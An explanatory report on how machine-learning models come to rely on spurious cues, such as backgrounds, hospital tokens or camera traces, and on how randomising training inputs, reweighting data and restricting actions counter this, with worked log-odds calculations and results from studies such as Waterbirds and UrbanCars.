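# Randomised training inputs and rules on actions as safeguards against learning the wrong cue

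## How a model comes to rely on the wrong cue

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Its makers don't have to specify what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, but the training process then determines which evidence the model uses. In any collection of examples, several properties correlate with the right answer, some of them by accident. A model that relies on an accidental correlation can score very well until that correlation no longer holds. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists models that classified images by the photographer's tag, and others that judged sheet metal by production speed instead of the relevant factor, the forces applied to it. Two broad safeguards are to randomise the accidental features of the training inputs and to restrict the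 actions that the finished model may take.

### Training on labels and training on reward

In supervised learning, people collect inputs, such as photographs, and attach to each one the answer they want, its label. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, its parameters. A loss function turns each prediction into a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label, and training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all n examples:

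best θ = the θ that minimises (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for an input, y for its label and ℓ for the loss. This rule is usually called empirical risk minimisation. The computer repeatedly takes a handful of examples, calculates which way to nudge each parameter to reduce the loss, and makes the change. The formula includes the inputs and labels but not how the model gets from one to the other. Two models that give the same predictions on the training examples therefore have the same loss, even if they use different properties of the input.

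Reinforcement learning replaces the labels with a reward, a number that the designers have tied to success. An agent, such as a program that plays a video game, observes part or all of the current state, meaning the whole situation of the game, and takes an action, such as a key press. It then receives a reward, the state changes, and the cycle repeats. The learned mapping from observations to actions is the agent's policy, and training adjusts it so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. Like a label, the reward does not indicate why a choice was right. An agent can stay competent in a new situation and still pursue a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

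### Cues, shortcuts and artefacts

A cue is any property of an input that a model can use to choose its output. The core feature is the cue the designers want it to use. For a program that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds, that is the look of the bird itself. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but may not do so in use, such as the lake behind a duck. Which cue counts as the core feature depends on the program's purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the background would be the relevant feature for sorting birds by habitat. Other authors call shortcuts spurious correlations or confounders, and some call reliance on them Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' faces.

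Some shortcuts reflect real patterns in the world, such as ducks spending much of their time on water. Others are dataset artefacts, which come from how people collected, labelled or generated the data. If a photographer signed every picture of a waterbird and none of a landbird, the signature would be an artefact, and it would no longer identify waterbirds in pictures taken by somebody else.

A model could ignore the shortcut and use the core feature, which is usually present too. The survey gives several reasons why models often don't. The shortcut may be easier to learn, or less noisy than the core feature, so that it predicts the training labels better. Very large models can also rely on the shortcut and memorise the few examples where it fails.

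### The network that detected the weather

The best-known illustration of an artefact is a story about tanks. In the usual version, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of them, and found that it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tried it on its own photographs and got results no better than chance. Someone noticed that the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather.

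The tank story probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected published versions going back to 1992 and found that they disagree on the decade, the army, whose tanks they were, whether the camera was on the ground or in orbit, and whether the network had picked up on cloud, shadow or the development of the film. None can be traced to a primary source. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), had already noted that a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart calls the story a "legend", and that Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book the same year without calling it one.

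Branwen traces the tank story to a question from the audience at a talk. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker described a network trained to detect tanks in pictures. Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone ever confirmed this. Branwen plausibly guesses that the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague, who published on tank recognition in aerial photographs in 1964. The Army classified the project's final reports, so nobody published a rebuttal, and people who retold the story began to present Fredkin's question as a finding. If Branwen's guess is right, the original network probably did not rely on brightness, because Kanal's group was already processing its images in a way that removed overall brightness.

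Branwen also doubts that a modern image network would fail in exactly this way, since engineers routinely brighten and darken training pictures at random and usually start from a network that already responds to edges and shapes. (He thinks wrongly specified objectives are a greater danger than biased data.) Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, tried to produce the failure in practice. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests on dark days, and used them to fine-tune CLIP ViT, a large pretrained image model. The classifier separated the training images perfectly. On a second collection with a weaker link between brightness and tanks, the separation disappeared, and in a random sample of 30 images the tank end of the ranking held more pictures without a tank than with one. Their post illustrates a product and gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't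 show how often such a failure would occur, but it is evidence against the idea that pretraining alone rules the failure out.

### Why a held-out test misses it

In the legend, the researchers followed standard practice by keeping half of their photographs out of training and testing the network on those. A held-out test detects a model that has memorised its examples, because memorised answers are useless on new ones, but it does not detect a shortcut. A random split leaves the accidental link between clouds and tanks equally strong in both halves, so a classifier that relies on clouds passes. The test estimates accuracy only on data from the same source, so it misses the errors the shortcut causes on data from elsewhere.

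There is a documented case in medicine. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on pooled images from two of them, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The network scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana.

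The two training hospitals recorded pneumonia at very different rates, in 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-ray, scored 0.861 on the pooled test. The team trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. One cue to the hospital was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify it. The pneumonia network's score fell to 0.805 and 0.733 when the team tested it on each training hospital separately, as expected if part of its pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart.

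Zech and colleagues then tested that explanation. They assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
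| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better a model did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, the worse it did on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how their images were labelled. Even so, the gap between the first and last rows is hard to explain without the shortcut.

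Later work has found the same pattern. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, and that using a dataset from a single region did not prevent the problem. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024) notes that developers still often test only on a subset of the sample they trained on. Müller and Berens (2026) compared countermeasures in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* and found that a model's reliance on a shortcut depended on how strongly the shortcut was correlated with the diagnosis in the training data.

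### Waterbirds

With hospital data, nobody knows every difference between the sites. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore built a dataset in which they controlled the shortcut. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A program that classified birds by background alone would be right 95% of the time on such data, but would misclassify every bird on a mismatched background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough mismatched images to measure accuracy on them.

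The key figure is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group of inputs it handles worst. The groups here are the four combinations of bird and background. A standard network classified all the training images correctly. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, weighted by each group's share of the training data, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

The team also tried two common ways of preventing a network from fitting its training data perfectly, and both made the results worse. With a strong penalty on large parameter values, average accuracy fell to 95.7% and worst-group accuracy to 21.3%. With early stopping, they fell to 93.8% and 6.7%. A network that cannot fit every example can most easily lower its average loss by fitting the common examples at the expense of the rare exceptions. Someone who watched only the average would have seen a drop of less than two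 points in the first case and three and a half in the second. Waterbirds is still used, for example in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026). Its main limitation is that its makers already knew the shortcut, because they had put it there.

### Why the data cannot settle which cue was meant

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows why no training method can, in general, pick out the core feature from the data alone. Its example is small enough to check by hand. The data are pictures of the digits 0 and 1, each drawn in red or green and given a label of 0 or 1. Half the pictures come from each of two sources, and nobody recorded which picture came from which.

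In the first account, the shape of the digit determines the label, apart from random errors, and the label then influences the colour. In the second, the colour determines the label, again apart from random errors, and the label then influences the shape.

| How often the cue matches the label | If shape is the stable cue | If colour is the stable cue |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, source 1 / source 2 | 75% / 75% | 80% / 70% |
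| Colour, source 1 / source 2 | 80% / 90% | 85% / 85% |
| Shape, pooled | 75% | 75% |
| Colour, pooled | 85% | 85% |

In the pooled data, both cues match the label in 63.75% of cases, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%, whichever account is true. The two accounts predict different data only when the shortcut changes.

Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested on new images in which the shortcut matched the label just 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached about 86% on the training data in both datasets, but on the new images it scored 80.1% where colour was the stable cue and 14.5% where shape was. A method designed to discover the hidden sources by itself had the opposite bias, scoring 67.2% where shape was stable and 17.8% where colour was. A third method, which was given the source of every picture, did reasonably well in both (66.4% for shape,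 84.7% for colour). The table shows why. Once the sources are separated, the stable cue is the one whose percentage stays the same across them.

A theorem in the same paper extends the point from toy digits to data from a broad class of causal processes. For any such process, there is always another that yields the same distribution of inputs and labels but has different stable features. Alavi restates this as a limit on any attempt to identify shortcuts without outside information. A method may still succeed through a built-in preference, say for shapes over colours, but the same preference will mislead it where colour is what matters.

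Statistical checks on the finished model also cannot establish that it ignores a suspect feature. Such a check measures whether the model's outputs are independent of the feature across a dataset. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) explains that a model that ignores the feature must pass, but that passing does not prove the model ignores it. The feature may take values that never occurred in the data once the model is deployed, or a hidden common cause may mask its influence. The direct test is to change only that feature in an input and see whether the output changes.

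### Two places to intervene

The missing information has to come from people who know what the task is, and they can supply it before training or after. Branwen reproduces an account by the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich that illustrates the first option. Dietterich's student workers photographed insects of 54 classes in alcohol, one single-class box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, and the classifier learned to use the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich's advice was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If the students had photographed the specimens in random order, the bubbles would have had no systematic connection with the class. The first safeguard follows this advice by setting accidental features of the training inputs at random, independently of the right answer.

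The other safeguard leaves the learned cue unchanged and limits what the model may do. The designers write rules for allowed behaviour, and a component outside the model blocks or replaces any action that could break them. This works better for robots and game-playing agents, which take actions, than for an X-ray classifier, which only outputs a score.

Together the two measures constrain a model through both its inputs and its actions, which this report calls "boxing in". Writers on AI safety also use "boxing" for a different precaution, confining an AI system to an isolated computer.

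## How randomising a feature stops a model from using it

A classifier that combines several cues does best on its training data if it weights each cue according to how often that cue is correct in the data. In a task with two equally common answers, randomising a shortcut makes it correct only half the time, so its best weight drops to zero.

### Weighing one cue against another

Suppose a program is trained to sort images of waterbirds and landbirds, with equal numbers of each. The bird's appearance indicates the correct label in 90% of the training images, and the background does so in 95%. The two cues are independent given the label, so a misleading background is no more common behind a waterbird that looks like a landbird than behind any other waterbird.

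If a cue is right with probability p, the odds in its favour are p/(1 − p). That is 9 to 1 for the bird and 19 to 1 for the background. When the cues are independent given the label, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the best classifier adds the log-odds, with a plus sign for a cue that points to "waterbird" and a minus sign for one that points to "landbird":

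score = ± log(0.90/0.10) ± log(0.95/0.05) = ± 2.20 ± 2.94

A positive score means "waterbird". A bird that looks like a waterbird but stands on land scores 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, so the classifier predicts "landbird". Whenever the bird's appearance and the background point to different labels, the classifier follows the background, so its accuracy is the same as if it used the background alone.

Suppose the makers toss a coin for each training image to decide whether the bird gets a water or a land background. The background then matches the type of bird half the time, so its log-odds are log(0.5/0.5) = 0 and the score depends only on the bird.

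| How often the background is right in use | Accuracy, trained on original images | Accuracy, trained on randomised backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% (uninformative) | 50% | 90% |
| 5% (reversed) | 5% | 90% |

Training produces these weights in simple cases. Alavi proves this for logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With unlimited data, the lowest-loss solution gives each cue a weight equal to its log-odds, and a randomised cue a weight of exactly zero. Deep networks come close to this result. Alavi trained some to tell cats from dogs in pictures with added marks, such as a border or a colour tint, that usually matched the label. The marks' average effect on the network's output was 5.27 when they were left alone and 0.10 when they were randomised.

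Randomising the shortcut helps even when the core feature is always right, although the log-odds argument might suggest it is unnecessary because the core feature's log-odds are infinite. Puli (2024), in *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution*, studied a linear model on data where the core feature determined the label perfectly and the shortcut was right 90% of the time. The model fitted all 1,000 training examples but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut was usually wrong. Standard training tends towards the largest margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples, and using the shortcut as well as the core feature widens that distance for most examples. The model then memorised the exceptions from their noise. In Alavi's simplified version of this case, which has no noise to memorise, randomisation again brings the shortcut's weight to zero,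 because the randomised shortcut points the wrong way in some examples and any weight on it would move those closer to the boundary.

### The cost of discarding an informative cue

Under training conditions, the model trained with randomised backgrounds is five percentage points less accurate than the model that relies on the background. It misclassifies the 9.5% of images in which only the background indicates the right label, but correctly classifies the 4.5% in which only the bird does.

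The loss in accuracy grows as the core feature gets weaker. In Alavi's cat and dog pictures, which were small and hard to classify, a network that used the added marks scored 99.2% on test images from the same source. A network could score about 73% using the animals alone.

Whether randomising the background is worth the lost accuracy depends on where the model will be used. In the example, the background is worth keeping as long as it indicates the right bird more than 90% of the time in use. A program that only processes pictures from one unchanging source might meet that condition, but somebody has to know this in advance, because the training data contain no information about future conditions. Average accuracy also doesn't show which cases the model gets wrong. The original model is 95% accurate overall but misclassifies every bird on a mismatched background, while the randomised model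 gets about 90% of those birds right. If those cases matter more than their number suggests, as a rare presentation of a disease might, randomising is worth the five-point loss in overall accuracy even when conditions never change.

### Crops, colour changes and new backgrounds

The cheapest way to randomise is to alter each picture slightly every time the network sees it. The software crops it at a random place, flips it, or shifts its colours. The makers only need to know that framing and colour do not determine the right answer, and they need no labels for the shortcut. (Colour changes would be a mistake in a program that sorts ripe fruit from unripe.)

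These changes don't alter what the background depicts. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) point out in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* that two crops of one photograph still show the same surroundings. Similarly, a photograph of a duck on a lake still shows a duck on a lake if the water is made slightly greener.

Background replacement deals with this by cutting out the object and pasting it onto another scene. It requires knowing that the background is the shortcut and having the object's outline in every image. The method works well where exact outlines exist. On Waterbirds, Alavi raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% with ordinary training to 94.0% with exact background swaps. Replacement does not remove a shortcut on the object itself, such as the lighting on a bird's feathers.

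Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, propose a method that does not require naming the shortcut. It searches each training image for the regions whose removal shifts the model's prediction towards another class, such as from goose to coot. It blurs or fills those regions, keeps the label, and trains the model on the altered image alongside the original. They report accuracy gains of 5.70% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and 18.04% on a variant called ImageNet-R. But the method hides whatever the model relies on most, which may be the core feature. In the paper's illustration, the hidden region is part of a swan, and the aim is to make the model use the other parts too. The method therefore spreads the model's reliance over more cues but does not determine which are legitimate.

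### Generated backgrounds

Image generators can now paint new surroundings for photographs that nobody composed from parts. Yadav and colleagues built a pipeline for this from existing models:

1. One model, Grounding DINO, finds the object from its class name, and a second, Segment Anything, traces its outline.
2. A third model, FLUX.1-Fill, repaints everything outside the outline according to a written prompt. For Waterbirds there were four prompts, describing an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest, so each training image gained two water variants and two land variants.
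3. The software pastes the original object back over the result, and discards any variant in which the detector no longer finds it.

The team then used the variants to train a network in two stages. In the first, the network was trained on pairs of images showing the same bird on different backgrounds. It had to give the two images similar internal descriptions, while keeping the descriptions of other images apart. Because the background differs within each pair, it does not help the network recognise which images belong together. In the second stage, the network learned to name the bird. After a short warm-up, this stage used group DRO, a training method from the original Waterbirds paper that gives extra weight to whichever group the model currently performs worst on.

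The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs, with standard deviations. The MetaShift task here is to tell cats from dogs, and the NICO++ task is to tell foxes from wolves. Both are tested in surroundings that never occurred in training. The team kept the two NICO++ test settings, autumn scenes and dim light, out of its prompts. DFR retrains only a network's last layer, on balanced data, and DaC recombines parts of existing images.

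| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 3.4 | 74.9 ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 67.1 ± 3.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
| DFR | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 3.9 |
| DaC | 92.4 ± 0.4 | 78.3 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 3.2 |
| Yadav and colleagues | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 3.8 |

The method does much better than ordinary training on all three datasets. It scores only a tenth of a point higher than the best earlier method on Waterbirds and NICO++, well within the variation between runs, and shows a clearer gain only on MetaShift.

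The improvement is also hard to credit to the generated images alone. When the team skipped the first stage and trained directly on the variants with group DRO, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, below the 91.6% listed for group DRO without generated images. Removing the warm-up lowered the method's worst-group accuracy to 87.7%. Removing the lower learning rates that protect the early layers during the second stage caused the largest drop, to 85.8%. The method also needs the background category of every training image, so someone must identify and label the shortcut beforehand.

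### Reweighting the data that exist

The makers can break the link between background and label without touching a pixel, by making the rare combinations count for more. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, call the accidental feature a nuisance, and their method nuisance-randomised distillation. Its first step gives each training example the weight

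weight = P(label) / P(label | nuisance)

In the bird example, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and a waterbird on land gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. The 95% of waterbirds on water and the 5% on land then carry equal total weight, as if a coin flip had decided each bird's background. Resampling has the same effect by drawing rare examples more often. Both reweighting and resampling need some examples of every combination of bird and background, because neither can fill in a missing combination. They also need a record of the nuisance, here the background, for each training image, but not for the images the finished model will see.

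That record can be crude. The team used only the outer border of each picture for Waterbirds, and a four-pixel border around each 32-by-32 image for chest X-rays. A separate model learns to predict the label from the border, and its predictions supply the denominator of the fraction.

Puli's dissertation reports results on tasks in which the nuisance matched the label in 90% of the training data and the test data reversed the relationship.

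| Task | Ordinary training: as in training / reversed | Reweighted: as in training / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 90% / 10% | 75% / 75% |
| Waterbirds | 91% / 66% | 85% / 83% |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 89% / 37% | 75% / 61% |

The results for the coloured digits match the log-odds calculation. Colour was right 90% of the time and shape 75%, so a model trained the ordinary way relied on colour, while one trained with reweighting reached the 75% accuracy that shape allows. The X-ray model improved greatly, but its accuracy still fell 14 points when the relationship reversed. The pneumonia images came mostly from one hospital dataset and the healthy ones mostly from another. Scanners alter the whole image, so the border probably captures only part of the difference between the datasets. Puli considers the absolute accuracy too low for clinical use.

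Puli and colleagues also tried generating new images for each combination of label and nuisance. This reached 68% accuracy on the reversed digits and 41% on the reversed X-rays. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real ones, possibly because there were only 3,510 training images. Image generators have improved a lot since then.

The second step, distillation, addresses a gap in the independence argument, which treats the core feature and the shortcut as separate cues even though a single measurement can mix them. Suppose the brightness of part of an X-ray equals y − z, where y is the severity of the disease and z is the machine's exposure setting. Randomising z independently of y stops the setting from predicting the disease, but brightness still rises with y, so the model will use it. If a hospital later gives sicker patients a higher exposure,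 so that z is about 2y, brightness becomes about y − 2y = −y, and the model predicts milder disease in sicker patients.

The remedy is to let the model use only a summary of the image chosen so that, in the randomised data, z adds no information about the label once the summary is known. If one measurement equals y − z and a second equals y + z, their sum is 2y, and the exposure z cancels. Training looks for the summary that best predicts the label, with a penalty for any remaining dependence on z. Puli and colleagues prove that a model built on such a summary does at least as well as guessing from the label frequencies alone, however the link between nuisance and label changes. Reweighting alone has no such guarantee. On artificial data with mixed measurements, accuracy fell from 84% to 39% with ordinary training when the link changed, and from 71% to 58% with the full method, where the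 best possible linear summary scores 62%.

The same reasoning shows another way to keep an informative cue. If the exposure setting will be available when the model is used, the best option in this framework is to train on randomised data with the setting as an input. In that data the setting can't predict the disease on its own, but the model can use it to subtract the effect of exposure from the brightness.

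Müller and Berens compared rebalancing with related methods on medical images, in tasks such as detecting fluid around the lungs when the diagnosis was correlated with the patient's sex. The best models were trained with oversampling of the rare combinations. Their internal representation had one part for the diagnosis and another for the confounder, and training penalised any dependence between the two. These models did better than models trained with oversampling alone and needed a similar amount of computation.

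All these forms of reweighting require someone to identify the nuisance. Puli's dissertation also describes a method that instead requires knowing the core feature. Cutting a picture into patches and shuffling them destroys the shape of the bird but keeps the colours and textures of the scene. A model trained on shuffled pictures must therefore rely mainly on the surroundings, and its predictions can replace the missing record of the nuisance. The patch size has to be chosen carefully, since small patches destroy the background too and large ones leave the bird recognisable.

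### Editing only part of the data

If the makers randomise the background in a fraction q of the images, the background indicates the correct label in (1 − q) × 95% + q × 50% of all images. Randomising half the images lowers this share from 95% to 72.5%, and the log-odds from 2.94 to 0.97. Alavi proves that, in logistic regression, partial randomisation shrinks the weight on the shortcut but does not eliminate it.

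How much this matters depends on the images. In the example, editing just over a ninth of them lowers the background's accuracy below 90%, and from then on the bird decides the answer whenever the two disagree. But real birds vary in how easy they are to recognise, and one half hidden in reeds may supply much less evidence than 2.20. If it supplies less than 0.97, the remaining weight on the background still decides the answer. Alavi therefore recommends editing every input.

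In Waterbirds, some of the correlation between bird and background remains because Yadav and colleagues kept the original photographs alongside four variants of each, two on water and two on land. By their counts, adding the variants lowers the share of birds on a matching background from 95% to about 59%, not 50%. They deal with the remaining imbalance by sampling the four groups equally in the second stage.

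An edit that fails to change the shortcut has the same effect as no edit. Alavi also tested automatically generated edits, and an automatic check accepted many that had hardly altered the scene: only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background from land to water or the reverse. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds came to 80.0%, against 94.0% with exact swaps. (Edits that damage the bird are a separate danger, as is the presence of several shortcuts at once.)

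### Traces of the camera

Most of the methods above start from some idea of what the shortcut or the core feature is. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) describe a shortcut that people looking at the pictures would be unlikely to suspect. They studied vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Earlier work had found that these numbers contain information about the camera that took the picture and how software later compressed, sharpened or resized it. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues investigated why.

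Camera settings are linked to a picture's subject because people photograph different things in different ways. In a collection of about 40 million captioned web images that still carried their camera data, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. ImageNet has a similar link between a picture's subject and its JPEG compression. The link is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the standard version and 0.067 in a larger one. But networks trained on the larger version consistently encoded more of these traces, and the traces interfered more with their classifications.

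To test the explanation, the team recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. A chosen percentage of images received their class's setting, and the rest received one at random. When all settings were random, the network's output contained almost no information about compression, less than after training on the original ImageNet. As the percentage rose, compression interfered more with recognition. Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed while the link between class and setting was weak, but fell once it was strong. Accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same scheme as the training set, so a held-out test from the same source would have given the worst models the highest scores.

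The web images gave a similar result for camera settings. The team drew three sets of 6.4 million images with a strong, natural or weakened link between subject and camera, and trained a network on each. The network trained on the set with the weakened link was best at recognising what the pictures showed.

Randomly applying colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring during training greatly reduced the networks' sensitivity to both compression and camera, although none of the three targets the camera. Blurring alone reduced sensitivity to compression but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. The combination also raised accuracy on images unlike the training set, from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. A layer added to finished networks and trained to hide the JPEG setting also reduced their sensitivity to other traces, such as those of resizing.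 However, networks that had learned to depend on compression were better at telling AI-generated images from real photographs, so the maker of a detector would want to keep these traces.

Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression setting, were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. They suspect that the generator had learned to reproduce the traces of this processing in its own training data, including which traces tend to appear with which subjects.

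## Several shortcuts, faulty edits and how to test the result

A photograph of a duck may have a lake in the background, a watermark and a particular colour balance. A classifier can use all three as shortcuts, and its makers may know how to randomise only one or two of them. Some of their edits will also alter the bird by mistake. Alavi extends the log-odds calculation for a single shortcut to cover both problems.

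### Adding up the cues

In Alavi's model there are two equally common answers. Every input has one core feature and several shortcuts, and each of these cues points to one answer or the other. The main version of the model makes four assumptions:

- As before, the cues are independent given the right answer.
- The classifier is linear, like logistic regression.
- Training data are unlimited, and every cue is sometimes wrong.
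- Every training input is an edited one. The edit sets all the covered shortcuts at random and changes nothing else. (The coverage is the set of shortcuts that the available edits randomise.)

As with a single shortcut, each cue's weight is its log-odds, which is zero for a covered shortcut. Take an input on which the core feature points to the right answer. The classifier gets it right exactly when the following sum, its margin, is above zero:

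margin = core weight + uncovered shortcuts that agree with the right answer − uncovered shortcuts that disagree

Suppose the core feature has a weight of 2.8 and three shortcuts, A, B and C, have weights of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The core feature is right in about 94% of the training data, and the shortcuts are right in about 88%, 82% and 73%, respectively. A flip group is the set of inputs on which a given set of shortcuts points to the wrong answer, so three shortcuts make eight flip groups. The table gives each group's margin, and a negative margin means that the classifier gets the whole group wrong.

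| Misleading shortcuts | Nothing randomised | Only B randomised | Only A randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| A | 3.3 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| B | 4.3 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| C | 5.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| A and B | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| A and C | 1.3 | −0.2 | 3.3 |
| B and C | 2.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| A, B and C | −1.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Randomising only B raises the worst margin from −1.7 to −0.2, which is not enough to correct any input. It also causes errors on the inputs where A and C mislead but B points to the right answer. B and the core feature together used to outweigh A and C on these inputs, and without B the margin falls from 1.3 to −0.2. These inputs are about 4.5 times as common in the training data as those on which all three shortcuts mislead, so the error rate under training conditions among inputs with an intact core feature rises from about 0.6% to 3.2%. Randomising only A makes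 every group correct, with a worst margin of 0.3.

Covering one more shortcut always raises the lowest margin, because in the worst group every uncovered shortcut counts against the right answer. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as coverage grows. An individual group can still get worse, and the model stops getting that group right exactly when the newly covered shortcut had favoured the right answer with a weight at least as large as the group's margin.

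The makers also need to randomise only enough shortcuts for the core feature to outweigh all the remaining shortcuts combined, as 2.8 outweighs 1.5 + 1.0. Starting with the heaviest shortcut achieves this with the fewest edits.

### Cars in the wrong surroundings

Alavi's result explains much of a pattern that *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) names after the fairground game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one. Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding a second object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as vans and trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object next to them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear just as often on country roads and next to cows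 or horses. The two shortcuts are independent given the type of car, so both are unusual in only 0.25% of the training images, or 20 out of 8,000.

An ordinarily trained network had 97.6% accuracy under training conditions. Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy dropped when the background, the object or both were unusual for the car. They repeated the test with group DRO, which gives extra weight to the group with the worst performance, and varied which shortcuts it had labels for.

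| Training method | Drop, unusual background | Drop, unusual object | Drop, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both shortcuts labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, only background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, only object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

With labels for one shortcut, the method reduced errors from that shortcut but more than doubled errors from the other. Three other methods that use such labels showed the same pattern. The most extreme result came from discarding common examples until the labelled groups were equal in size. With only the objects labelled, the drop on unusual backgrounds reached 60.2 points.

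The last column also fits Alavi's rule. When both shortcuts misled, all four methods did better than ordinary training, whichever shortcut had labels. A developer who checked only worst-group accuracy would therefore have seen an improvement and missed the new errors, so Li and colleagues report the three drops separately.

The rule does not explain every case. CutMix, a common technique that pastes a patch of one training image into another, reduced the drop for unusual objects to 4.8 points but raised it to 45.0 for unusual backgrounds and 86.5 when both were unusual. In Alavi's model, removing a shortcut can't make the worst case worse, so CutMix must have done something else, such as making the background more useful to the network.

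In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found signs that shortcuts compete. They trained networks on pictures with informative backgrounds, informative watermarks or both, and tested them on pictures with mismatched ones. Networks trained with only the background shortcut did worst, those with only the watermark did best, and those with both came in between. Adding the watermark evidently made the networks rely less on the background. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut can make a model rely more on a strong one. In the main version of Alavi's model, by contrast, the remaining weights stay the same, and a group gets worse only because it loses a cue that happened to help it.

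Li and colleagues also found the effect in ordinary photographs. Many carton pictures in ImageNet's training set carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks had learned to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images cut the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Randomising the texture or background of the training images made networks rely slightly more on the watermark, by one of the team's two measures. Those edits leave the watermark in place, and changing the texture can make it stand out more.

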